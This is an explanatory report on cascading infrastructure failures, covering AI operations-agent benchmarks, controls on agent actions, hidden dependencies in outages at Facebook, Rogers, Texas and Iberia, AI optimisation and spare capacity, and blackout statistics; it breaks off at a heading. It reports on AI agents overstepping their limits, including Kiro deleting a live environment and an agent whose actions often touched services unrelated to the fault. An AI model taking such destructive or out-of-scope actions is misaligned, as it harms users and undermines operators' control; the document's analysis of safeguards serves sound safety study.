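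| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Average time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 76% | 61% | 12 minutes |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 79% | 55% | 13 minutes |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70% | 64% | 53% | 6 minutes |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40% | 40% | 27% | 22 minutes |

The averages count each attempt that ran out of time as 30 minutes. Most of these averages are much shorter than the human response times above, but the comparison is biased toward the agents because they worked on small test systems and didn't need approval from anyone.

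When Clark and colleagues added minor, unrelated faults, every agent diagnosed fewer problems correctly. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly and sometimes ignored evidence of the real cause. This tendency is a serious weakness in a cascade, where the most visible symptom may be far from the original fault.

The agents also struggled with unfamiliar kinds of failure. The three agents with stronger models both diagnosed and repaired 58–64% of problems from two 2025 benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Their success rate fell to 15–28% on 13 new problems, which included hardware faults and metastable failures. In the metastable cases, no agent identified both conditions that together kept the system overloaded. The percentages for the new problems are uncertain because each is based on only 39 attempts. Claude Code did better on these problems with the distracting faults than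 without them.

The older benchmarks may also have been too easy. Clark and colleagues report that a program could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems just by repeatedly restarting software.

Agents that misdiagnosed a problem still repaired it in 22–62% of cases, often by trying a remedy that usually works for the same symptom. This restores service sooner, but the underlying defect may remain.

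### Tests on overlapping faults

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made the task more realistic by giving agents a service to run for 90 minutes. About 60 faults arrived during the first hour, and about six were active at any time. Nobody told the agents when a fault had occurred. Every two minutes, an agent received the latest alerts and had 110 seconds to investigate and act.

The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It combined fixed rules for grouping alerts with a language model for diagnosis, and located 49% of the faults. But no method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active, and a program with fixed rules and no language model did as well at this as any AI agent.

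The low repair rate partly reflects a strict deadline. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removed it, so many of the repairs in Clark's test would have come too late. In one case, Claude Code correctly identified the failing service but tried two useless configuration changes first. It reached the right remedy, reversing a recent change, two minutes before the fault ended, too late for the repair to take effect.

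Tian and colleagues also measured users' loss of service compared with a run in which nobody intervened. This is the most useful measure for judging automated repair, because an agent can fix one fault and cause another. They tested nine of the methods with two language models each, and the fixed rules alone. Of these 19 setups, 12 reduced the loss of service, by up to about 23%, and 7 increased it, by up to about 50%.

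The results depended heavily on the choice of model. Eight of nine methods reduced the loss with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with four of nine with Kimi K2.5. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Tian and colleagues limited spending to less than $8 per run, and neither benchmark used the most capable models available by late 2026, so newer agents may do better.

Evidence from real operations is scarcer. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, classified 508 studies of monitoring and diagnosis. Of those whose evidence it could grade, only 16% relied on production data or deployments. AWS and Microsoft both offer operations agents, but that does not show how often the agents' repairs work. The Kiro incident does not give a failure rate either, because Amazon did not say how many changes the agent had made without trouble.

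### Limits on what agents may do

Peer review could have stopped Kiro from deleting a live environment if the reviewer had understood the plan. Its main drawback is delay. In the earlier example, a 10-minute review doubles the number of failed servers. Bainbridge's argument also applies to reviewers. An engineer who has not followed the incident may have little basis for rejecting a confidently worded proposal, and may approve it for that reason.

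A rate limit caps how much an agent can change in a given time. If it can restart only 5% of servers every 10 minutes, a bad decision does limited damage before someone notices. But the same limit slows a good repair, so restarting 80% of the servers would take more than two and a half hours. Operators could let the limit rise after the first group of servers has stayed healthy under normal traffic.

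Reversible actions let an agent correct its own mistakes. Stratus can undo a failed repair and try another, and Clark and colleagues credit this ability for its high repair rate. The evidence for this is weak, because Claude Code repaired nearly as many problems with the same model and did better than Stratus when there were distracting faults. Undoing a change may also leave its effects in place. An agent can restore a network route in seconds, but the interruption may already have filled queues elsewhere.

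A list of forbidden actions is useful but not enough. In Tian's test, a separate program checked what each agent tried to change and blocked anything outside the test system. No agent attempted a forbidden operation, but when an agent called ReAct ran on one of the models, 35% of its actions affected services unrelated to the fault it was trying to fix.

A reasonable compromise is to let agents make small, reversible changes immediately but require approval for deletions or changes to many servers. These limits should apply to an agent's combined changes, since a hundred small changes can do as much harm as a large one. Software outside the agent should enforce the limits, so that an engineer with broad permissions cannot accidentally pass those permissions to the agent, as Amazon says happened with Kiro.

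### Whether automated repair does more good than harm

The main argument for automated repair is that its successes are invisible. When a program replaces a broken server in seconds, users notice nothing and nobody writes a report, so a list of major outages includes the repairs that went wrong but not the far more numerous ones that worked. This argument is convincing for simple programs. Power grids could not run safely without protective relays, and large cloud services have too many server faults for people to handle individually.

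One large outage can outweigh thousands of small ones, so counting successful repairs is not enough to judge automated repair. Suppose a service has 10,000 faults a year, and each would cut off 1% of users for 30 minutes without automation. The total loss would equal 3,000 minutes of complete outage. If automation prevented all of it but caused one extra 24-hour outage for everyone, it would add 1,440 minutes and still reduce the total loss. If each fault affected only 0.1% of users, automation would prevent the equivalent of 300 minutes, and the same 24-hour outage would increase the total loss.

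To settle the question, operators would have to record every automated repair, including the successful ones, and measure how many users lost service and for how long. They would also need to know what would have happened without the repair. For minor faults, they could randomly delay the automatic repair in a small share of cases and compare the results. They could first let AI agents propose repairs without carrying them out. Engineers could then compare the proposals with their own decisions, although this would not show how the system would have responded to the proposed repairs.

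Such trials would measure the everyday benefit much sooner than the risk of a disaster. If an agent causes a major outage once in 10,000 repairs, a trial of 1,000 repairs has about a 90% chance of including none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, operators would need about 30,000 repairs. They could pool their records to reach that number sooner, but an agent that is safe in one company's system may not be safe in another's.

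## Hidden dependencies and recovery from outages

A large outage can take away the network, passwords or electricity that engineers and repair programs need to fix it, and owners often discover this dependency only after the outage has begun.

### Why dependencies stay unknown

Some dependencies lie several suppliers away. *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, 2020) gives the example of Pinterest, which became unreachable in October 2016 when attackers overloaded Dyn, a DNS provider. Pinterest used the content-delivery network Fastly, which used Dyn, so Pinterest could have known all its direct suppliers without knowing that it depended on Dyn.

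Other dependencies are commercial secrets. Companies rarely publish where their servers are or which cables carry their traffic, so a customer who pays two providers for safety may not know that both rent space in the same building. Companies may also withhold details after a failure. Rogers, the Canadian operator, redacted parts of an independent review of its 2022 outage, and in August 2024 the firm Vaxination Informatique asked the regulator to disclose them, according to CRTC's *General Information*. The version published that November still had many redactions.

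A dependency may also matter only in an emergency. Few companies needed their disk encryption keys until CrowdStrike's update crashed their computers, sometimes including the server that held the keys.

### How many websites rely on the same providers

Kashaf and her co-authors examined the 100,000 most popular websites in 2020. They counted a dependency as critical if the website had no substitute for the provider. By this measure, 89% critically depended on an outside company for DNS, content delivery or certificates, which prove a website's identity to a browser.

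Indirect dependencies made a few providers far more important than they seemed. A browser may ask the authority that issued a website's certificate whether the certificate is still valid, and it needs DNS to find the authority's servers. DigiCert, the largest authority, relied entirely on the DNS provider DNSMadeEasy. Only 1% of websites critically depended on DNSMadeEasy directly, but the figure rose to 25% when dependencies through DigiCert were included. For the three most important DNS providers together, it rose from 40% to 72%.

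These indirect figures probably overstate the danger, because many browsers load the page anyway if the authority does not respond. A wrong response can do more harm than no response. In 2016, the authority GlobalSign mistakenly reported valid certificates as revoked, which blocked access to Dropbox, the Guardian and other websites. The problem lasted over a week because computers had stored the wrong response. The figures are also dated, since Let's Encrypt, the second-largest authority in the study, stopped offering this online check in 2025.

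The direct figures are more reliable, and they show that publicity alone changed little. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of websites that critically depended on one outside DNS provider rose by 4.7 percentage points, despite the attack on Dyn. It fell by 2 points among the 100 most popular websites, whose owners can better afford a second provider. Some providers made it impossible to use a second one. Cloudflare, for example, required its customers' DNS traffic to pass through its own network.

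Kashaf and colleagues measured from one location on the US East Coast and could not see where providers hosted their servers, so two DNS companies that looked independent in their data might have shared a data centre.

### Circular dependencies

In a circular dependency, a system needs something in order to start or be repaired, and that thing itself needs the system. Suppose a company runs four services:

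| Service | What it needs in order to start |
|---|---|
| Network | Its settings, from storage |
| Storage | Login, to check who is asking for files |
| Login | The network |
| Website | Login and storage |

The first three services depend on one another in a loop. If all four services stop, none can restart, even though none is broken. The fourth, the website, is outside the loop but cannot start until the others do.

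Someone has to supply one missing item from outside the system. If an engineer has a copy of the network's settings on a laptop, the company can start the network, then login, storage and the website. With an emergency password that lets storage start without login, the company can instead start storage first, then the network, login and the website. The laptop copy may be out of date, and a thief could misuse the password. Neither item helps if its only copy is in the storage that is down.

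During ordinary maintenance, the company restarts one service at a time while the others keep running, so the loop causes no trouble and nobody notices it until all the services stop at once.

### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers were doing routine maintenance on the backbone, the company's private network between its data centres. Facebook (2021) explains that a command meant to check available capacity disconnected the whole backbone. A program should have blocked the command but failed to do so because of a bug.

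Facebook's DNS servers were at smaller sites and still worked. They were programmed to withdraw their own internet routes if they lost contact with the data centres, because losing contact usually means that a site's own connection is faulty. This time every site lost contact, so all the servers withdrew their routes and nobody outside could find Facebook. One shared fault was handled as if it were many local ones, as sometimes happens with automated repair programs.

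The failure also disabled the networks and tools that engineers needed to repair it. They could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and Facebook's out-of-band network, a separate route for controlling equipment when the main one fails, was down too. Many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. The company sent people to the data centres, but strict security slowed their entry, and the routers were designed to be hard to modify even with physical access.

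Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that staff were locked out of their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. The badge failure may not have delayed the repair, since Facebook attributes the delay to the general security of its data centres.

Once the backbone was working, engineers restored services gradually. Electricity use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* puts the outage at more than five hours, and ThousandEyes' *Facebook outage analysis* puts it at more than seven. The gradual return may explain part of the difference.

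Facebook considers better daily security worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That tradeoff is reasonable for the routers, but guards with mechanical keys and a printed list of engineers could let people into the building faster without making it much easier for an intruder to get in.

### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers used one core network for both mobile and fixed-line services. At 04:43 on 8 July 2022, staff removed a filter during an upgrade, and the resulting flood of routes crashed the core routers within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), the independent review, describes three dependencies that slowed the repair:

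- The management network, which engineers used to control the equipment, ran over the core that had failed. The operations centre had no connection from another company, so staff had to travel to the routers.
- Employees used Rogers phones and internet connections. The company had to send out SIM cards from other operators before some of them could talk to each other.
- Engineers could not at first read the error logs on the failed routers. They had also made several changes that night and did not know which one to reverse.

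Rogers took about 14 hours to identify the cause of the outage. When it restarted the mobile network, it limited how fast phones could reconnect to prevent a flood of messages.

The outage also blocked many emergency calls. The radio masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers and did not switch to another operator to call 911. Those callers might have been safer if the masts had failed completely.

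Rogers had rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but after the early phases went well, its risk-assessment algorithm rated the sixth phase as low risk. Rogers therefore carried out that phase without laboratory testing or senior approval. Success in earlier phases was poor evidence that a different change would be safe, and the low rating did not reflect how hard the core would be to repair.

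### Texas, February 2021

In Texas, the electricity and gas industries depend on each other. Many power stations burn gas that arrives by pipeline as they need it, and they store little on site. Gas producers use electricity to run pumps, compressors and processing plants.

A severe winter storm froze equipment in both the gas and electricity industries. Early on 15 February, the grid's frequency spent more than four minutes at a level so low that generators would have started to disconnect after nine. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off customers, eventually reducing demand by up to 20,000 MW. The cuts affected some gas facilities because most such facilities had not been registered as critical. With less electricity, they produced less gas, which left power stations short of fuel and made it harder to end the cuts.

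Gas production was already falling from the cold when the cuts began, so the loop made the crisis worse but did not start it. A joint inquiry by NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission attributed about 44% of the generators' outages, reductions and failed starts to freezing, and about 31% to fuel problems, mostly with gas. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days, and over 200 died.

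To break the loop, utilities had to keep electricity flowing to the gas facilities, which required knowing where they were. Imports could have helped, but the Texan grid's only links to its neighbours are small direct-current ones, which limit how much power it can import while protecting it from failures in their grids.

### How to restart a grid

The power cuts in Texas prevented a complete collapse of the grid. After a collapse, ERCOT would have needed a black start, which means restarting the grid without outside power. An ordinary power station cannot begin a black start because it needs electricity for its own pumps, fans and controls. A black-start station has its own source, such as batteries or a diesel generator. Hydroelectric stations are well suited to black starts because they need little power to let water into the turbines.

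The black-start station energises a line to a larger station, which uses the power to start its own equipment. Operators then connect customers in small blocks, because a large block could slow the generators until they disconnected. Customers may also use more power than before the outage, since every fridge and heater on the line switches on at once. To join two working sections, called islands, operators must match their frequency and voltage and make sure their currents rise and fall together.

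Suppose a grid has two black-start stations and each has an 80% chance of starting. If their faults are independent, the chance that both fail is 4%. But in the Texas storm, most of the generators that ERCOT kept for black starts also had failures, often because of the same cold.

### The Iberian restoration

The blackout of 28 April 2025, which followed a rapid rise in voltage, required a restart on a much larger scale. Spain could draw on live grids in France and Morocco. Portugal's only neighbour by land was Spain, so it had to begin with a black start. The times below are Spanish, an hour ahead of Portugal, and come mainly from ENTSO-E (2025) and PAC World, a trade publication:

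| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The blackout is complete |
| 12:35 and 12:43 | Portugal asks two power stations, Castelo do Bode and Tapada do Outeiro, to make a black start |
| 12:44 | The first line from France, near the western end of the border, is live again |
| 13:04 | The link from Morocco is live again |
| 13:35 | The link from France near the eastern end of the border is live again |
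| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two stations start, after failed attempts, and form two islands |
| 18:36 | The first line between Spain and Portugal reconnects |
| 21:35 | A larger line between them reconnects in the south |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| about 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |

Portugal needed nearly 12 hours to restore power and Spain about 15 and a half, often rounded up to 16. In Portugal, failed starts took up about three and a half hours before the first power island was running. Restoration went faster once the line from Spain reconnected.

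Spain took longer despite outside help, probably because it had more than four times as much demand to restore. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain also used its own black starts and had eight islands running by 15:30, but that repeated disconnections of some lines set the work back. Operators can't rush restoration, because lightly loaded lines could push the voltage too high again.

The end times are for the transmission grid. Many homes got power back much earlier, and a few waited longer. Red Eléctrica (2025) says that 99.95% of Spanish demand had been restored by 07:00.

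### After service returns

After an outage ends, a system still has to process the requests that accumulated while it was down. An office system that receives 100 requests an hour and can process 150 will have 2,400 waiting after a 24-hour outage. It can clear only 50 of these an hour while keeping up with new ones, so it needs another 48 hours to catch up. If it could process 200 an hour, it would need 24 hours. In November 2026, Microsoft took about 12 hours to clear its email backlog after the main disruption ended.

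After an outage, it can be hard to find out which work is complete. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, a commentary on the Microsoft outage, describes a hypothetical AI agent that orders supplies for a hospital. The supplier accepts an order, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, so the agent's records still show the order as unfinished. The hospital may pay twice if the agent orders again, or run short if it waits.

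The usual protection is to give each order a unique number. If the same number arrives again, the supplier's computer returns the earlier confirmation instead of creating a second order. This works only while the supplier keeps the number on record, and it does not help if an employee has meanwhile placed the order by telephone. Someone then has to compare the hospital's records with the supplier's. The commentary also recommends checking that the original spending approval is still valid, and warns that staff cannot stop an agent if their override depends on the login service that has failed.

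After Microsoft began to recover from the outage, Hamilton's city council in New Zealand kept online payments closed over the weekend and reopened services one at a time after checks. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines for two days because lawyers could not reliably receive the email codes they needed to file documents. England's NHS Supply Chain had delays to incoming orders, but its warehouses kept working and staff could use the telephone. The account that describes these effects contains no evidence that AI agents caused duplicate orders after the outage.

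Hamilton's caution inconvenienced residents, who had to pay at the counter or wait. For a bill, a few days' delay is better than a wrong record, but a hospital short of medicine might reasonably risk a duplicate order.

### Which preparations have worked

Planners need dependency maps for their simulators, but there is little direct evidence that the maps shorten outages. After the 2021 storm, Texas passed a law requiring officials to map the gas and electricity facilities that depend on each other. ERCOT then got through the winter storm of December 2022 without ordering power cuts. Texas had also made power stations prepare for cold, and the later storm was shorter, so the map may have helped only a little. Maps also go out of date and can help attackers choose targets.

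The case for out-of-band access rests mainly on outages in which engineers lacked it. Rogers has since built a physically separate management network, bought backup connections from other companies and given its incident staff phones on other networks. CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), a letter from the regulator, says that these measures addressed the cause of the outage. That is a judgement about the design, since only another core failure or a deliberate test would show whether engineers could get access. Facebook's existing out-of-band network failed during its own outage. Out-of-band access also gives intruders another way to attack the network.

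The evidence for drills is somewhat better. Facebook had long run "storm" drills that deliberately took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and it credits them for a restart without further large failures. But this is the company's assessment of its own preparations, and nobody knows how the restart would have gone without them. The drills had never included the loss of the backbone, so they did not reveal that the repair tools would become unavailable too.

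Digital Substation reports that the Iberian investigation led to calls for mandatory black-start tests every three years and after major changes to a station's voltage control or protection. A test can reveal a flat battery or a faulty setting before a blackout. It should include energising a line and supplying another station, because a generator that starts alone may still fail when it has to carry load.

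Switching off one data centre or power station at a time will miss a circular dependency, where systems need each other to start, if the sites still running supply what those systems need. Few companies would risk shutting everything down to find one, but they could build a small, isolated copy of their most important services and try to start it from nothing, using only what engineers would have in a real outage.

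## Whether AI optimisation removes spare capacity

Spare servers and generators help infrastructure survive failures and recover from them. The rest of the time they look like waste, and companies often buy optimisation software to cut that waste. If AI does this better than people can, infrastructure may have less spare capacity. But AI might also predict demand well enough that a smaller reserve is just as safe.

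### What AI does in infrastructure today

AI can forecast, advise operators or control equipment directly. Grid operators use machine learning to predict demand and wind and solar output, and retailers use it to predict sales. These forecasts don't change spare capacity by themselves, because a person or a conventional program still decides how much generation or stock to hold. The FAA's SMART system recommends actions to people.

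Direct control is easiest to document in cloud computing. *Autopilot* (Google, 2020) describes a system that sets how many copies of a program run and how much processor time and memory each may use. The system combines machine learning on records of earlier runs with hand-tuned rules. Another example is Cloudflare's bot detection, whose models learn from the traffic passing through the network, as the company's *Code Orange* (2025) explains. By contrast, the protective relays and routing software in the failures described above are conventional automation.

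### The pressure to use up slack

The cost of idle capacity appears in a company's accounts every month, but the benefit appears only when a rare failure happens. If a failure has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years of records will contain no example of it. A program that learned only from records without the failure would probably treat the reserve against it as worthless.

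Competition adds to the pressure. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes an organisation that can work in many ways within three limits. If it spends too much, it goes bankrupt; if it demands too much work, its staff cannot cope; and if it takes too many risks, it has accidents. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, which moves the organisation towards accidents. Safety campaigns only partly counteract this. People also do not know exactly where the safety limit is, so they may cross it by mistake.

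Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. People responsible for cargo, passengers, schedules and docking had each tried to save time or money. None of them could easily see how far the others had reduced the ferry's safety margin.

Rasmussen explains both Bhopal and Chernobyl as the result of drift under competitive pressure. Perrow had left both accidents out of his theory because people made large, avoidable mistakes. Rasmussen's account has the advantage of explaining why many people might make such mistakes at once, although Chernobyl is an odd example, since a Soviet state power station had no commercial competitors. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a simulation, which shows that his reasoning is consistent, but not how often real organisations behave this way.

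An AI optimiser could speed up the drift, because it can find thousands of small savings that no manager would have time to look for. It could also slow the drift if separate software enforced a minimum reserve, because the optimiser could not ignore that rule as tired or hurried staff might. Managers could still lower the minimum, however, and they are under the pressure that Rasmussen describes.

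### How delays grow near full capacity

The simplest model of a queue shows why running close to the limit is risky. Requests arrive at random moments, one server handles them in turn, and the time each one takes also varies randomly. Then

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − load)

If a server can handle 100 requests per second and receives 80, a request spends an average of 1/20 of a second in the system, or 50 milliseconds. At 95 requests per second the average is 1/5 of a second, four times as long. The busier server also copes much worse with small changes:

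| Load (requests per second) | Average time | If load rises by 4% | If the server loses 10% of its capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 21 ms | 25 ms |
| 80 | 50 ms | 60 ms | 100 ms |
| 95 | 200 ms | 833 ms | The queue keeps growing |

A larger system can run closer to its limit without longer delays. With a capacity of 400 requests per second and a load of 380, the average time is again 50 milliseconds, although the system is 95% full. An optimiser that measured only delays might therefore rate this system as safe as the small one at 80%. But if the larger system lost 10% of its capacity, it could handle only 360 requests per second and the queue would keep growing.

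### Highly optimized tolerance

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, studied systems that designers tune to the shocks they expect. Their model is a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square is empty or has a tree. A spark lands on one square, and if there is a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it. In a forest planted at random, planting too densely reduces the number of trees that survive, because one fire can burn most of the forest.

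Carlson and Doyle then assumed that sparks were more likely in some places than others. A program added trees one at a time, placing each where it would most increase the expected number of trees left after a fire. The resulting forest had barriers of empty squares separating blocks of trees, which were small where sparks were common and large where they were rare. On average, trees still covered more than 90% of the grid after a fire.

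A simpler example shows the drawback. Suppose 90% of fires start in the northern half of a forest, and there are enough firebreaks to divide the whole forest into eight blocks. Each fire burns one block. The best plan is to have six small blocks in the north and two large ones in the south:

| Where fires start | Average loss with six blocks north and two south | Average loss with four blocks in each half |
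|---|---|---|
| 90% in the north, as expected | 10% of the forest | 12.5% |
| 90% in the south | 23.3% | 12.5% |

The optimised plan saves 2.5 percentage points when the forecast is right but loses almost 11 when it is wrong. In Carlson and Doyle's model, the optimised forest was also very sensitive to construction mistakes, because a single tree in a barrier could let fire through to the next block. They suggest planting fewer trees than would give the highest yield, which adds slack.

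The model also produced a heavy-tailed distribution of fires, in which very large ones are far more likely than under a bell curve. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that the mathematical version of the theory obtains a power law, which is one such distribution, only by assuming others. This criticism matters little for the argument about slack, because the example with eight blocks does not need a power law, and Carlson and Doyle themselves call the power law the least important feature of their theory.

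A larger problem, as they also say, is that the model represents no real system. They suggest that computer networks are similar, because a network tolerates the loss of a router but is extremely sensitive to software bugs. The Iberian blackout also fits, because the grid's automatic load shedding was set up to handle a shortage of generation but not high voltage. Neither example shows that a less optimised design would have done better overall. In the model, fires were much smaller on average in the optimised forest than in a random one.

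### Whether AI can save capacity safely

With better forecasts, the same reserve gives more protection against forecast errors. Suppose a grid operator's demand forecasts are typically off by 5%, and it keeps a reserve of 15% of demand, three times that error. If AI halves the error, the same reserve covers six times the typical error. The operator could instead cut the reserve to 7.5% and be as well protected against forecast errors as before. But the smaller reserve could not cover the sudden loss of a power station that supplies 10% of demand, whereas the old one could.

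Google's Autopilot cut both slack and memory failures. Slack, the gap between the resources a job may use and what it actually uses, was 46% for jobs managed by hand and 23% for jobs under Autopilot. If these are shares of what a job may use, a job that uses 100 units of memory would reserve about 185 units when managed by hand and 130 under Autopilot. Autopilot also reduced the number of jobs severely affected by running out of memory by a factor of ten.

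This is good evidence that people often put slack in the wrong places. It is weaker evidence about cascades, because large outages are rare, while jobs run out of memory often enough for a program to learn from the records.

*Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) went further by predicting the peak use of a whole machine. Tasks rarely peak at the same moment, so a machine can accept more tasks than their separate limits would allow. On machines running Google's internal services, the method raised usable processor capacity by 10–16%. In simulations, it also led to fewer errors than policies based on each task's own allocation.

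The saving depends on the tasks staying independent. If each of 100 independent tasks needs two units of processor time for 10% of the time and one unit otherwise, their total is usually close to 110 and almost never exceeds 125, so a machine with 125 units seems large enough. But if another zone fails and its traffic makes every task busy at once, the tasks need 200 units. Google's London customers had a similar problem in October 2026, when programs moved to the two healthy zones and used up the spare capacity there.

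Operators can instruct the optimiser to keep reserves. For example, they could require enough capacity to survive the loss of any one zone and let the optimiser find the cheapest way to provide it. This prevents the optimiser from removing that reserve as waste, but it protects only against the events the operators specified.

The effect on safety also depends on what operators do with the capacity that AI frees. Google could keep it for emergencies or fill it with more work, and the two results above do not show which it did. Neither result covers power grid reserves or warehouse stock. A fair test in those areas would compare reserves and shortages before and after a company adopted AI, while accounting for other changes such as new solar farms or suppliers.

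Systems with spare capacity can still fail. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft's Charles Lamanna said the company had enough spare capacity before its November 2026 outage, but a software defect brought the servers down.

### Faster repairs and less testing

AI can find such defects early. Digital Watch's *Microsoft restores Exchange and Teams after Microsoft 365 disruption* mentions MDASH, a Microsoft system of AI agents that has found critical security flaws in Windows. Somebody then has to write, test and install a patch for each flaw. Testing time is also a form of slack, and patches may arrive faster than staff can test them.

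According to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), the security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. If one fix in 10,000 caused a serious outage, a company that installed 60 fixes a month would have about a 7% chance of such an outage in a year, and one that installed 1,200 a month would have a 76% chance. The real increase in risk is probably smaller, because one update can fix many flaws and few companies use all of Microsoft's products.

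Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 shows that an urgent security change can cause a failure. The company was trying to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular package for building websites. Cloudflare does not attribute the flaw's discovery to AI. The company sent a change to its whole network at once, and for about 25 minutes it failed to serve traffic for 28% of the applications behind that network. It has since begun work to release such changes in stages.

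### The dispute over the outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations had outages within a week in November 2026, and many people suspected a common cause. The organisations gave separate explanations:

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A defect in a fix from July, together with extra traffic and reduced capacity |
| 13 November | FAA | A flood of network traffic that overwhelmed older equipment |
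| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | An unspecified technology problem |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Planned maintenance, according to the Russian technology site iXBT |

The Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with the discussions, reported that bank executives and NSA officials had privately given Congress a more general explanation, blaming attempts to fix flaws that AI had found. An unnamed congressional official said organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also pointed to patching on a much larger scale. The next day he told a House committee that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related. Both statements could be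 true if the same pressure to patch led to separate mistakes.

The two largest outages fit this explanation poorly. Microsoft had installed its defective fix gradually, months before the failure, and later ruled out AI tools as a cause. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the FAA's contractor was replacing an old copper line because it was due to be discontinued, so the work was not a rushed security patch.

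JPMorgan's failure fits the private explanation better. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official, quoted by Fox Business, who traced the failure to software the bank had released that morning. Nobody has said publicly whether the release fixed a security flaw or, if it did, whether AI had found the flaw. The explanation is also convenient for the organisations that gave it, because responding to a new threat sounds better than releasing faulty software.

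Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI could be contributing to the outages in a different way, through systems able to write and change code. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, asked several specialists about this. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, said the outages had very little in common. She described them as cascading failures, a decades-old problem that had nothing to do with AI-written code. David Woods, a safety researcher who studied how automation can hinder aircraft crews, blamed organisations for removing cross-checks, tests and safeguards to work faster and more cheaply.

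Fong-Jones's explanation is better supported for Microsoft, where the sequence of failures is well documented. But both explanations could be right, since Fong-Jones's covers how an overload spread and Woods's covers why the defences were weak. Woods's view is close to Rasmussen's and would apply whether people or AI wrote the code. To test it, investigators would need to know which checks each organisation had dropped, and the public accounts include little about this.

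There are also more ordinary explanations for the outages. *Is Everything Broken?*, a post on an engineering manager's blog, Rands in Repose, notes that many companies make complex changes in November to prepare for holiday shopping. It also argues that lay-offs, which companies justified by expecting AI to raise productivity, removed staff who knew how old systems worked. The outages may not need a special explanation, since Downdetector, which collects users' reports of problems, recorded fewer major outages than usual over the 30 days.

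Companies can reduce the risk from patching before the dispute is settled. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted about 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. A company could patch those flaws at once and test the other fixes for longer. But attackers with AI may start using a flaw before anyone notices, so fixes for exposed systems such as login servers should be held for less time than fixes for a program that only a few employees can reach.

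## How large cascades can become

Most cascades stop early, so outage records contain many small failures and a few very large ones. Researchers use these records to estimate how quickly outages become rarer as they get bigger. Power grids have the best records because American utilities must report large blackouts to the government.

### Heavy tails in blackout records

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, studied 211 US blackouts from 1984 to 2002. Blackouts that cut off more than about 230,000 customers fitted a power law, which is one kind of heavy-tailed distribution. The probability density, which describes how common blackouts of about a given size are, was proportional to

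size^(−2.3)

The share of blackouts that exceed a given size falls as size^(−1.3), more slowly than the frequency of blackouts of a particular size, because it includes all larger blackouts. So blackouts that exceed ten times that size are about 20 times (10^1.3) rarer.

Suppose an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, also makes a tenfold increase in size 20 times rarer. The two distributions still disagree enormously about a hundredfold increase:

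| Size compared with the starting size | Share that exceed it, power law | Share that exceed it, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 100 times | 1 in 400 | 1 in 200 trillion |

The variance, the usual measure of spread, depends on the squares of the sizes. With a density exponent of 2.3, each tenfold range of sizes adds about five times as much to the variance as the range below it, so the variance is infinite. The mean is finite, but a few huge events strongly affect any average calculated from real data.

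Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, estimated that the average blackout above 100 MW on the western US grid cuts off about 1,500 MW. In a simulation based on 22 years of records, the average for a single year came within 500 MW of that figure only 15% of the time, and a ten-year average did so only slightly more than half the time.

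Large blackouts also account for most of the expected damage, which planners would miss if they prepared only for typical blackouts. If the cost of a blackout rises with its size to the power 1.5, because larger blackouts last longer, blackouts above 1,000 MW carry about 12 times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If the cost is proportional to size, the ratio falls to less than three, but the larger blackouts still account for most of the risk.

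### How far the fit can be trusted

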